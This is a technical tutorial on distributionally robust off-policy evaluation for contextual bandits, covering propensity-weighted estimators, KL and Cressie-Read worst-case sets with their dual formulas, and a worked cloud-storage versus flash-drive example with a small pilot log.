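# Worst-case evaluation of contextual bandit policies from logged data when the environment may shift

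## Logged decisions, a new policy and a changed environment

Distributionally robust off-policy evaluation is a statistical method for judging a decision rule before anyone uses it. It uses records of another rule's decisions to calculate a lower bound, which is the lowest average reward the new rule would earn in any environment within a stated distance of the one that produced the records. The method suits promotional offers, pricing, lending and medical treatment, where testing a bad rule on real people costs money or does harm.

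In a contextual bandit problem, a decision maker sees some information about a case (the context), chooses one action from a fixed list, and receives a reward for that action only. The choice does not affect later cases.

Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a firm that has learned from its American sales which product to offer to which customer. It now wants to enter Europe, where it has hardly any transactions to learn from. The context is what the firm knows about a customer, such as age, income and education; the action is the offer; the reward is the sale. A small version with invented numbers will do for most of what follows. The firm sells cloud storage and flash drives, half its American customers are younger and half older, and a purchase counts as a reward of 1. The purchase rates are these:

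| Customer | If offered cloud storage | If offered a flash drive |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60% | 20% |
| Older | 10% | 30% |

The firm has a log of n triples (xᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ) but does not know this table. Each triple holds a context, the action taken and the reward that followed. Every customer has a potential reward R(a) for each action a, which is what the firm would have earned by taking that action. The log records only the potential reward for the action taken. An environment is a joint distribution of the context X and all the potential rewards, and P0 denotes the environment that produced the log.

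The rule that chose the recorded actions is the logging policy, π0 (many authors say "behavior policy"). The probability π0(a | x) with which it picks action a in context x is the propensity. The rule under judgment is the target policy, π. Its policy value in an environment P is the average reward it earns there:

V(π; P) = E_P[ R(π(X)) ]

Suppose the American logging policy offered each customer a flash drive with probability 0.9 and cloud storage with probability 0.1, regardless of age. The target policy offers cloud storage to every younger customer and a flash drive to every older one. Its value under P0 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

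### Recovering the value from the log

Suppose the log contains 1,000 customers whose purchases match the table exactly. They made 260 purchases, so the average recorded reward is 0.26. This is the average reward of the logging policy, which mostly offered flash drives to people who did not want them.

Averaging only the rows where the recorded offer agrees with the target policy still gives too low an estimate. There are 500 such rows, with 165 purchases, so the average is 0.33, well below 0.45. These rows contain 450 older customers and only 50 younger ones, because the logging policy rarely made younger customers the offer that the target policy would make. Younger customers are half of all customers, and the new policy does best among them, so underrepresenting them lowers the average.

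Inverse propensity scoring repairs the proportions. Each row gets the weight wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π0(aᵢ | xᵢ), and the estimate is the weighted average

IPS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

The weighting works because an action that the logging policy chose one time in ten counts ten times when it appears, so the logging probabilities cancel on average. If q(x, a) is the mean reward of action a in context x, then Σₐ π0(a | x) · [π(a | x)/π0(a | x)] · q(x, a) equals Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a), which is the target policy's mean reward in that context. In the example, the 30 purchases by younger customers count 10 each and the 135 by older customers count 1/0.9 each, which gives a total of 450 and an estimate of 0.45.

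The drawback of this estimator is that it can have high variance. In their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) show that the variance grows roughly with the square of the weights. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 people account for two thirds of the estimate. If 60 younger customers had happened to receive the cloud offer instead of 50, and 36 of them had bought, the estimate would have risen to 0.51.

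The self-normalized form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

SN(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

It works because the weights have an expected value of 1, so when a sample's total weight is too high, the numerator and denominator both increase and much of the error cancels. In the unlucky sample, the weights sum to 1,100 and the estimate is 0.46.

Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, point out two further advantages. The self-normalized estimate always lies within the range of the observed rewards, and adding a constant to every reward moves the estimate by exactly that constant. Plain inverse propensity scoring guarantees neither. The self-normalized estimate has some bias in finite samples, but it converges to the true value as the log grows. In simulations in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*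 (2023), self-normalization reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others, and occasionally increased the error slightly.

A different route is to fit a model r̂(x, a) of the reward and average its predictions for the actions the target policy would take. This avoids large weights, but any systematic error in the model passes straight into the answer. The doubly robust estimator combines the reward model with the propensities:

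DR(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Here r̂(x, π) is the model's prediction averaged over the target policy's actions. The estimator uses the reward model as a baseline and corrects it with the weighted residuals, so it works if either the reward model or the propensities are accurate.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give an exact formula for the bias of the doubly robust estimator. It is the absolute value of the average of (1 − ϱ)Δ over the target policy's choices, where Δ is the reward model's error and ϱ is the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one. The errors in the propensities and the reward model are therefore multiplied together. Suppose the firm had to estimate its propensities and got them 20% too low for the actions the target policy takes, while its reward model was 0.10 too high everywhere.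 Inverse propensity scoring would have a bias of about 0.11, the reward model alone 0.10, and the doubly robust estimator 0.025.

Dudík and colleagues also compared the estimators on nine public classification datasets. In each of 500 repetitions, they hid every outcome except that of one randomly chosen action. They could check the estimates against the true answer because the full datasets contained every outcome. With exact propensities, inverse propensity scoring and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error. The linear reward model on its own was far more biased.

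### Three assumptions

These calculations rest on conditions that Blanchet and colleagues also adopt for the worst-case problem.

There must be no hidden confounding, meaning that the logged action must be independent of all the potential rewards given the recorded context: (R(a¹), …, R(aᵈ)) ⊥ A | X, where d is the number of actions. This condition fails if a salesperson makes better offers to customers who seem keen but records only their age. The better offers will then look more effective than they are. A firm that randomizes its offers by a known rule satisfies the condition by construction, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes.

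Overlap requires a constant η > 0 with π0(a | x) ≥ η for every context and action. For inverse propensity scoring to be unbiased, something weaker is enough, namely that the logging policy gives a positive probability to every action the target policy might take. The stronger version also caps the weights at 1/η, which keeps the variance finite. (In the example η is 0.1 and no weight exceeds 10.)

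Finally, rewards are bounded, with 0 ≤ R(a) ≤ M for some known M. For example, M = 1 if the reward indicates whether a customer made a purchase. We discuss hidden confounding and failures of overlap later.

### When the environment changes too

Nothing so far helps the firm with Europe. The estimate of 0.45 answers a question about American customers, and a longer American log would only answer it more precisely. To see why, write out the distribution that generated the log as a product of three factors,

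p0(x) · π0(a | x) · p0(r | x, a)

and then the distribution that will govern the target policy in the new market,

p1(x) · π(a | x) · p1(r | x, a)

Multiplying by π/π0 turns the middle factor of the first line into the middle factor of the second and leaves the outer factors unchanged. Propensity weighting therefore corrects fully for the difference between the two policies but does not correct for any difference between the two environments. The two differences are easy to confuse because people call both "distribution shift" and treat both by reweighting.

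The same problem arises when the new environment is the same setting a month later. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, observe that the usual estimators give the value a policy would have had in the past, and analysts then use this number as a forecast. The forecast is sound only if the distributions of contexts and rewards stay the same.

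A change in p(x) is a context shift, or covariate shift. If only 20% of European customers are younger and the purchase rates stay the same, the target policy's value drops from 0.45 to 0.36. Blanchet and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a policy serves a small group badly (their example is educated women over fifty in rural areas). This barely lowers the policy's average value in the old market, where the group is rare, but lowers it considerably in a market where the group is common.

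Context shift can also occur within a single log. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) uses tutoring records in which the contexts are estimates of student proficiency. Later rounds contain only the students who stayed, who may be more motivated or more able than those who left. Their longer records also yield more precise estimates, which vary more from student to student.

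A change in p(r | x, a), called a reward shift or concept drift, means that the same kind of customer responds differently to the same offer. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that young, educated Americans may store their data in the cloud while their counterparts in some emerging markets prefer flash drives because privacy rules differ. Suppose the two purchase rates for younger customers swap, so that 20% buy cloud storage and 60% buy a flash drive. The target policy's value falls to 0.25, while the value of offering everyone a flash drive rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Someone using the American log would have ranked the two policies in the wrong order and, with enough data, would have been completely confident in that ranking.

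Reward shift can occur within a single market. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) studied 140 text-message campaigns that a telecommunications company in the Middle East ran over 96 weeks, covering about 580,000 customers, with randomly chosen control groups. Customers responded less the more offers they had already received, and recovered only slowly. A log from early in such a program would therefore overestimate the value of any policy that keeps sending messages. Whether this counts as a reward shift depends on the context variables, because reward shift partly reflects what the context leaves out. If the context includes the number of earlier messages, the response to a given context may be stable while the number of customers with a long message history changes.

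These shifts affect how well methods work in practice. In *Targeting Prospective Customers*, Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2019) trained seven machine-learning methods on data from one large field experiment with promotions and tested the resulting policies in another. Methods that model the customer's response performed best when the training data were ideal, but they lost this advantage when the data had problems that included both context shift and reward shift.

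An analyst who knows something about the new environment can correct for the shift directly. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) covers the case where the analyst has a sample of contexts from the new environment, without actions or rewards, and the reward distribution has not changed. Each row then needs an extra weight p1(x)/p0(x). In the example this is 0.4 for younger customers and 1.6 for older ones, and the weighted average is 0.36, the correct value. A firm must estimate this ratio even if it randomized its offers and recorded every propensity, because propensities contain no information about the mix of customers in Europe.

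An analyst cannot detect a reward shift from contexts alone, and needs either outcomes from the new environment or a reason to think that its rewards resemble some already on record. Shimizu and colleagues rely on regularities that recur, such as weekdays and seasons. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, combine whatever log the new hospital or country already has with logs from similar ones, and warn that pooling all the data can introduce substantial bias. A firm that has not yet opened in Europe may have none of this. It can still consider the worst-case value, which is how well the target policy would do in the least favorable environment that is not too far from P0.

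A doubly robust estimator protects against errors in the analyst's models, not against a change in the environment. Even with a perfect reward model, perfect propensities and unlimited American data, it would return 0.45, which is correct for America but 0.20 too high for the market where younger customers prefer flash drives. Distributionally robust evaluation addresses changes in the environment by estimating the lowest value over a set of environments around P0, instead of the value under P0. This still requires propensities or a reward model, and errors in these can make the estimate wrong, just as in ordinary evaluation. An analyst may therefore want both kinds of protection, and Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, built an estimator that provides them.

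## The worst-case value and how it reduces to one number

To say that an environment is "not too far from P0", one needs a measure of distance. Blanchet and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new environment P it is

D(P ‖ P0) = E_P[ log(dP/dP0) ]

where dP/dP0 is the ratio between the probability of an outcome under P and its probability under P0. An outcome here means a customer together with all of that customer's potential rewards. The divergence is the average of the log ratio over outcomes as they occur in P, with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two environments are identical and positive otherwise. Strictly speaking it is not a distance, because D(P ‖ P0) and D(P0 ‖ P) usually differ.

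In the storage firm example, if Europe differs from America only in having 20% younger customers instead of 50%, the divergence is 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) = 0.19. If the two purchase rates of younger customers swap instead, the divergence is 0.36 (assuming that, within an age group, wanting cloud storage is independent of wanting a flash drive). If the new environment consists of just one part of the old population, and that part made up a share s of the whole, the divergence is log(1/s). A radius of 0.1 therefore includes any part that made up at least 90.5% of the old population, and a radius of 0.7 includes any half.

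The uncertainty set of radius δ contains every environment within that divergence:

U(δ) = { P : P ≪ P0 and D(P ‖ P0) ≤ δ }

The condition P ≪ P0, called absolute continuity, means that anything with probability zero under P0 also has probability zero under P. The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest value it has anywhere in the set:

V_δ(π) = inf { E_P[R(π(X))] : P in U(δ) }

If the new environment lies in U(δ), the policy's average reward there will be at least V_δ(π), whether the contexts, the rewards, or both change. No higher bound holds for every environment in U(δ), because the policy's average reward equals V_δ(π) in at least one of them.

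The worst-case value covers only environments in the set, and the policy may earn much less outside it. We have to assume that Europe is in the set, because we cannot confirm it from the American log. The worst-case value is also not a forecast, since the policy would earn more in most environments in the set and nothing makes a new market tend toward the worst one.

### A coin flip against a sure thing

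Consider a policy whose reward under P0 is 1 or 0 with equal chance, so that its value is 0.5. How far can this value fall within a radius of 0.1? The cheapest way to lower the chance of a reward from 0.5 to y is to shrink the probability of every success by one common factor and raise that of every failure by another. The resulting environment has divergence

y log(y/0.5) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/0.5)

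This expression is zero at y = 0.5 and rises steadily as y falls. Setting it equal to 0.1 gives y = 0.280, which is the worst-case value. (With only two possible rewards, solving this one equation is always enough. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses its mirror image, for a probability that rises in the worst case, in a problem with many steps.)

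Now take a second policy that earns exactly 0.45 every time. It is worse than the coin flip under P0, but its worst-case value is still 0.45, so at a radius of 0.1 it beats the coin flip by a wide margin. The ranking reverses at a radius of only 0.005, the divergence needed to lower the coin flip's value to 0.45.

The constant reward cannot fall at any radius, because every environment in the set is absolutely continuous with respect to P0. These environments can make existing outcomes more or less common, but they cannot create new ones. When every outcome under P0 has reward 0.45, every reweighting of those outcomes has mean reward 0.45.

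Whether that is reassuring depends on why the reward is constant. Suppose the 0.45 is a commission that a partner company pays for each referral, and the American partner has never missed a payment. A European partner that sometimes fails to pay is infinitely far from P0 in KL divergence, so the set excludes it at any radius. The set also excludes a partner that pays 0.44 each time, because KL divergence ignores how close two outcomes are. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) criticizes KL sets partly for this reason, and also because they can give too much weight to a few extreme observations. A type of customer who never appears in America is also missing from every environment in the set. Comparing the coin flip with the sure thing is therefore fair only if the sure thing would also be sure in Europe, which the firm has to judge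 using information from outside the data.

Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that sets based on transport distance, covered in a later section, can avoid it. Those sets allow new outcomes but are harder to compute with.

### Replacing the search over environments

With two possible rewards, the worst-case value is the root of one equation. In general, finding it requires searching over every joint distribution of contexts and potential rewards, which is an infinite-dimensional problem. Hu and Hong (2012) showed in *Kullback-Leibler divergence constrained distributionally robust optimization* that this problem reduces to a search over a single number. They worked with costs, where the worst case is the highest value, so the signs below are the reverse of theirs.

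Let Y = R(π(X)) be the reward that the target policy earns, and let E₀ be the average under P0. The derivation begins by describing an environment P through its ratio L = dP/dP0. The policy's value in P is then E₀[LY], and the divergence is E₀[L log L]. The problem becomes

minimize E₀[LY] subject to E₀[L log L] ≤ δ, E₀[L] = 1 and L ≥ 0

Every term in this problem is an average under P0. The problem is convex because the objective is linear in L and the function L log L is convex.

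The next step replaces the limit on divergence with a price. For a price α > 0 per unit of divergence, consider

E₀[LY] + α( E₀[L log L] − δ )

For any environment in the set, the term in parentheses is zero or negative, so the whole expression is at most the policy's value there. For every α, minimizing the expression over all L, inside the set or not, therefore gives a number no higher than the worst-case value.

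That minimization has an explicit solution. Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero at each outcome gives Y + α(log L + 1) + λ = 0, where λ is a constant that enforces E₀[L] = 1. Solving for L and normalizing gives

L* = exp(−Y/α) / E₀[exp(−Y/α)]

Its logarithm is −Y/α − log E₀[exp(−Y/α)]. When this is substituted back, the two terms containing E₀[L*Y] cancel, and what remains is −α log E₀[exp(−Y/α)] − αδ. Since this is a lower bound for every α, the best one is the highest:

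V_δ(π) = max over α ≥ 0 of { −α log E₀[exp(−Y/α)] − αδ }

We still need to justify the equality, because the right-hand side could be too low. The slope of the bracketed expression in α is the divergence of the environment described by L*, minus δ. At a peak with α > 0, the slope is zero, so that environment has divergence exactly δ and belongs to the set. The penalty term is then zero, and the expression equals the policy's value in that environment. Since the expression is a lower bound for every environment in the set and this one attains it, it is the minimum. Hu and Hong prove this in full, including the case where the peak is at α = 0.

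For the coin flip, E₀[exp(−Y/α)] is ½(1 + exp(−1/α)), and the expression to maximize takes these values at δ = 0.1:

| α | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 0.2799 |
| 1.06 | 0.2802 |
| 2 | 0.238 |
| 5 | −0.025 |

The peak is at α = 1.06, and its value agrees with the 0.280 found directly. The table also shows that a poor choice of α is safe as long as the average under P0 is exact, since it only makes the bound lower than necessary.

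The search is easy in practice. The expression is concave in α, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. Blanchet and colleagues show that the best α is at most M/δ, where M is the largest possible reward. Larger values of α make the expression negative, so they cannot give the worst-case value, which is at least zero when rewards are nonnegative. In the example, the search only has to cover α from 0 to 10.

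Like Hu and Hong, Calafiore (2007) and Wang and colleagues (2010) studied KL sets, as Love and Bayraksan note in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*. Blanchet and colleagues applied the result to logged decisions. It is especially convenient there because the formula's only unknown is an average under P0, the environment that produced the log, and propensity weighting can estimate that average.

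### What the worst environment looks like

In the worst environment, the probability of each outcome is its probability under P0 multiplied by the ratio L*, which is proportional to exp(−Y/α). Low rewards therefore become more common and high rewards less common. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. The tilt weakens as α grows, and a large α leaves P0 almost unchanged.

The storage firm's target policy sells to 45% of American customers. At a radius of 0.1 its worst-case value is 0.235, with α = 1.02. The tilt multiplies the probability of each sale by 0.52 and that of each failed offer by 1.39, which changes the market as follows:

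| | America | Worst environment at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of younger customers | 50% | 43% |
| Younger customers who buy cloud storage | 60% | 36% |
| Older customers who buy a flash drive | 30% | 14% |
| Value of the target policy | 0.45 | 0.235 |

Both kinds of shift occur together, since the group that buys more becomes smaller and both groups buy less. Most of the drop in the policy's value comes from the lower purchase rates. With the American rates, the policy would still have a value of 0.43 in a market with 43% younger customers.

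*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) argues that sets of this kind are so large that they lead to overly conservative policies. The table partly supports this criticism, because a firm may have good reason to think that Europeans respond to offers much as Americans do. The bound then mainly protects the firm against a difference it does not expect. A later section covers sets that limit changes in contexts and changes in rewards separately.

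The worst environment also depends on the policy. Blanchet and colleagues show that if the potential rewards are independent given the context, they stay independent after the tilt, and their proof shows that the tilt does not change the rewards of the unchosen actions within each context. So in the target policy's worst environment, younger customers still buy flash drives 20% of the time. Offering everyone a flash drive would earn about 0.165 in that market, but that policy's worst-case value is 0.078, which it earns in a different market. Because each worst-case value is calculated under that policy's own worst conditions, comparing two of them does not show which policy would do better in any one market.

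### When α is zero

As α shrinks toward zero, the tilt becomes extreme and the expression in the dual formula approaches the lowest reward that can occur under P0. For continuous rewards, this is the essential infimum, the highest level that the reward almost surely does not fall below. Hu and Hong state that the best α is zero exactly when the lowest reward has positive probability κ under P0 and δ ≥ log(1/κ).

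The customers who bring the lowest reward have share κ, so by the earlier rule for parts of a population, an environment consisting only of them has divergence log(1/κ). Once the radius reaches log(1/κ), the set contains a market in which nobody buys, and the bound falls to zero. This happens at a radius of 0.69 for the coin flip and 0.60 for the storage firm's target policy.

When sales are rare, the worst-case value reaches zero at a much smaller radius. If 5% of customers buy, a radius of 0.051 is enough for the shifted population to consist entirely of the 95% who don't. The firm would then learn nothing from a worst-case value of zero at δ = 0.1, since it already knows that rewards cannot be negative. Many advertising and promotion problems have response rates around 5% or lower, so a radius that is modest for one application can be useless for another.

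The constant reward is an extreme case of the same rule. Its lowest value has probability 1, and log(1/1) = 0, so the best α is zero at every radius. The dual expression is 0.45 − αδ, which is highest at α = 0. If the reward has a density that is positive down to its minimum, no single value has positive probability, and the best α is always above zero.

### Only the policy's own reward counts

Contexts do not appear in the dual formula, which depends on the policy only through E₀[exp(−Y/α)], and so only through the distribution of the policy's rewards. Two policies with the same reward distribution under P₀ therefore have the same worst-case value at every radius, even if they treat customers very differently.

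The set of joint distributions within δ of P0 and a set of the same radius on the single variable Y allow exactly the same average rewards. Merging outcomes never increases KL divergence, so if an environment's joint distribution is within δ of P0, its distribution of Y is also within δ of the distribution of Y under P0. Conversely, reweighting whole outcomes according to Y alone can produce any change in the distribution of Y, and the divergence between the joint distributions then equals the divergence between the distributions of Y.

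The bound is therefore the same whether a given spread of rewards comes from noise or from differences between customers. For example, every customer might buy with probability 50% under one policy, while under another every younger customer buys and no older customer does. Both policies give rewards of 1 or 0 with equal chance, so both have a worst-case value of 0.28 at δ = 0.1. A change in the age mix alone could lower the second policy's value to 0.28 but would not affect the first's. An analyst concerned only about the age mix would want to treat the two policies very differently, but a single ball around the joint distribution does not allow that.

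The bound also holds in any environment where the distribution of the policy's own reward is within δ, even if the environment as a whole is further away. The market where younger customers' purchase rates swap has divergence 0.36, well outside a set of radius 0.1. But the share of customers who buy under the target policy only falls from 45% to 25%, a divergence of 0.086. The bound of 0.235 therefore still applies, and the policy's value there is 0.25.

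### The cost of a small radius

When δ is small, a simple approximation replaces the dual formula:

V_δ(π) ≈ E₀[Y] − √( 2δ · Var₀(Y) )

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derived it by expanding the solution in powers of √δ, for any outcome that varies under P0 and does not have heavy tails. For the coin flip, whose variance is 0.25, it compares with the exact answer like this:

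| δ | Best α | Worst-case value | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.52 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 0.05 | 1.54 | 0.343 | 0.342 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.280 | 0.276 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.195 | 0.184 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.092 |

The loss grows with the square root of the radius, so the first small amount of protection lowers the value the most. A radius of 0.01 already lowers it by 0.07, while a radius ten times as large lowers it by only about three times as much. This is why such a small radius reversed the ranking of the coin flip and the sure thing.

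The approximation also shows that, for small radii, choosing policies by their worst-case value amounts to preferring a high mean and a low standard deviation. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that reducing the standard deviation deserves to be a goal in its own right. They call it the worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the average outcome deteriorates as the model becomes slightly wrong. They also argue that nobody can judge whether worst-case methods are too conservative, a common criticism, without measuring how much the caution reduces this sensitivity. They propose plotting the mean against the sensitivity for a range of radii to show how much of the mean is given up for each reduction.

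Variance does not distinguish between unusually good and unusually bad outcomes, and the difference matters at larger radii. The next term in Lam's expansion is δ·κ₃/(3 Var₀(Y)), where κ₃ is the average cube of the deviation from the mean. It raises the worst-case value when the unusual outcomes are good and lowers it when they are bad. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time have the same variance, so the approximation subtracts 0.097 from each value at δ = 0.1. The exact worst-case values are 0 for the first policy, a loss of 0.05, and 0.827 for the second, a loss of 0.123. The approximation is therefore too optimistic for a policy that usually works but occasionally fails badly, as many medical treatments do.

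### Other divergences and the tails they penalize

KL divergence is one member of a larger family. An f-divergence measures the difference between two environments as

D_f(P ‖ P0) = E₀[ f(dP/dP0) ]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The function sets the price of each reweighting, so its shape determines which changes are cheap and which are expensive. Blanchet and colleagues extend their results to the Cressie–Read family, which has a parameter k:

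f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1))

As k approaches 1, this becomes t log t − t + 1, which gives the KL divergence. At k = 2, it is ½(t − 1)², a form of the chi-squared divergence.

The worst-case problem again has a dual. For a general f it involves two unknown numbers, but Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for k > 1 one of them can be eliminated. In terms of rewards, their result is

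V_δ(π) = max over α of { α − c · ( E₀[ (α − Y)₊^m ] )^(1/m) }

with m = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)δ)^(1/k). The notation (α − Y)₊ means α − Y when this is positive and zero otherwise. The dual variable α now has a different role from the one it has in the KL formula. It is a threshold on the reward scale, and the formula counts only rewards that fall short of it.

The worst environment now multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to (α − Y)₊ raised to the power 1/(k − 1), instead of applying an exponential tilt. For k = 2, the factor is proportional to the shortfall (α − Y)₊ itself. Outcomes with rewards above the threshold α get zero probability, whereas the exponential tilt makes high rewards rarer but never removes them while its α is above zero.

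For the coin flip at δ = 0.1, the worst-case value is 0.276 with the chi-squared set and 0.280 with the KL set, so the choice of divergence hardly matters. The chi-squared threshold is 1.62, above the highest reward, so both outcomes keep positive probability in the worst case. Whenever the threshold is above every reward, the chi-squared value is exactly the mean minus √(2δ · Var₀(Y)), a formula that is only approximate for KL divergence.

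The KL and chi-squared sets differ when failures are rare. Suppose a policy earns 1 except in one case in a thousand, when it earns 0. At the same radius of 0.1, the KL set contains environments where the failure rate reaches 3.7%, but the chi-squared set allows only 1.5%. Making a rare outcome t times as common adds a term to the chi-squared divergence that grows like t², but the corresponding KL term grows only like t log t, so the gap is large at t = 37.

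According to Duchi and Namkoong, the set generally shrinks as k rises, and the worst case becomes less severe. This describes large reweightings well, but it is not a strict ordering, since the worst case for the coin flip is slightly more severe under chi-squared than under KL. An analyst who wants protection against rare failures becoming common should choose a k close to 1, but the answer will then depend heavily on outcomes that appear only a few times in the log.

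Heavy-tailed losses limit this choice. Hu and Hong show that if a policy's losses are unbounded and large ones are not rare enough, the worst case over a KL set is infinitely bad at every positive radius. They show the same for several other measures, including total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The Cressie–Read sets with k > 1 require only that the loss raised to the power m have a finite average. This problem does not arise for the storage firm, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it would matter to an insurer or a lender that records losses in money without a cap.

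Gotoh and colleagues show that, for small sets, total variation penalizes the range of the rewards, which is the gap between the best and worst possible outcome, whereas the smooth f-divergences all penalize the standard deviation. The policy that fails once in a thousand cases and the coin flip have the same range, so a small total variation set lowers the value of both by the same amount, while a KL set lowers the first much less. Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing the divergence according to which of these sensitivities the decision maker wants to control. Duchi and Namkoong consider the right choice of f and δ an open question and suggest testing the candidates on deliberately dissimilar parts of the data.

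## Estimating the worst-case value by reweighting the log

Propensity weighting can estimate the average E₀[exp(−Y/α)] in the KL dual formula because the logging probabilities cancel for any function of the reward.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning in Offline Contextual Bandits*, turned this into an estimator. They are the same four researchers as Blanchet and colleagues, whose longer paper keeps only the version given here:

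1. Give each record the weight wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π0(aᵢ | xᵢ). If the target policy always takes one particular action in each context, this is 1/π0(aᵢ | xᵢ) when the recorded action matches and zero when it doesn't.
2. Pick a trial value of α and average wᵢ exp(−rᵢ/α) over the log.
3. Divide by the average weight. The result is Ê(α) = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−rᵢ/α) / Σᵢ wᵢ.
4. Compute the objective −α log Ê(α) − αδ, and adjust α until the objective stops rising. Its highest value is the estimate.

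Newton's method does the adjusting. It fits a parabola to the objective at the current α and jumps to the parabola's peak. The slope of the objective is D̂(α) − δ, where D̂(α) is the divergence between the tilted log and the weighted log. Its second derivative is −v̂(α)/α³, where v̂(α) is the variance of the rewards in the tilted log. Each step is therefore

α ← α + α³ · (D̂(α) − δ) / v̂(α)

If the tilted log is further than δ from the original, α goes up and the tilt weakens. (The derivatives printed by Blanchet and colleagues lack a factor of n in the denominators. Those in the conference paper have it.)

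### Eight customers

Suppose the storage firm has a small pilot log in which it offered cloud storage with probability 0.25 and a flash drive with probability 0.75, regardless of the customer's age. The target policy still offers cloud storage to younger customers and flash drives to older ones.

| Record | Customer | Offer | Purchase | Propensity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Younger | Cloud | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
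| 2 | Younger | Flash | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Younger | Flash | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | Younger | Flash | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | Older | Flash | 0 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 6 | Older | Flash | 0 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 7 | Older | Cloud | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | Older | Cloud | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The weights add up to 6.67, so the average weight is 0.833. After division, record 1 has 60% of the total and records 5 and 6 have 20% each. The ordinary self-normalized estimate of the policy value is therefore 0.6, and Ê(α) is 0.4 + 0.6 exp(−1/α). At a radius of 0.1, starting from α = 1, Newton's method goes like this:

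| α | Ê(α) | D̂(α) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.621 | 0.121 | 0.3769 |
| 1.093 | 0.640 | 0.102 | 0.3779 |
| 1.106 | 0.643 | 0.100 | 0.3779 |

The estimated worst-case value is 0.378. In the environment that gives this value, record 1's share falls from 60% to 38%, and the share of each of the two older customers who bought nothing rises from 20% to 31%.

The starting point matters because a step can make α negative, where the formula is not valid. From α = 2, the first step lands at −0.21. Blanchet and colleagues guarantee fast convergence only from a start close enough to the peak, and Kallus and colleagues, who solve a similar equation, move any negative α back to the positive side. For small radii, a good start is the square root of Var(Y)/(2δ), which is 1.095 here. Si and colleagues print this approximation without the 2. For the coin flip at δ = 0.01, the correct α is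 3.52, and the approximation gives 3.54 with the 2 and 5 without it. Because the slope only decreases, bisection between 0 and M/δ also works, and it is slower but cannot diverge.

### Why the weights must average one

The first algorithm in the conference paper left out the division in step 3. Si and colleagues added it later in the paper to stabilize the search for a good policy, and wrote that the two versions perform similarly when evaluating one fixed policy. Kallus and colleagues found a much larger difference in their simulations, where the version without the division sometimes returned infinity.

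To see how this can happen, write w̄ for the average weight. Without the division, the average in step 2 is w̄ · Ê(α), and the logarithm splits the product:

−α log( w̄ · Ê(α) ) − αδ = −α log Ê(α) − α( δ + log w̄ )

Leaving out the division is thus the same as using the correct estimator with the wrong radius, δ + log w̄ instead of δ. In the pilot log, log 0.833 is −0.182, so a radius of 0.1 becomes −0.082. The penalty on α has turned into a bonus. As α grows, −α log Ê(α) settles at the weighted average reward of 0.6, while the bonus keeps growing:

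| α | Objective with division | Objective without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.559 |
| 10 | −0.412 | 1.411 |
| 100 | −9.40 | 8.83 |

Without division, the objective has no maximum when δ + log w̄ is negative, or equivalently when the average weight w̄ is below exp(−δ), even though no customer can bring a reward above 1. Kallus and colleagues derive the same condition differently in an appendix, by showing that the slope of the undivided objective approaches −log w̄ − δ as α grows. An average weight above 1 is less harmful but still distorts the estimate. For example, when w̄ = 1.1, the estimator in effect uses a radius of 0.195 instead of the requested 0.1.

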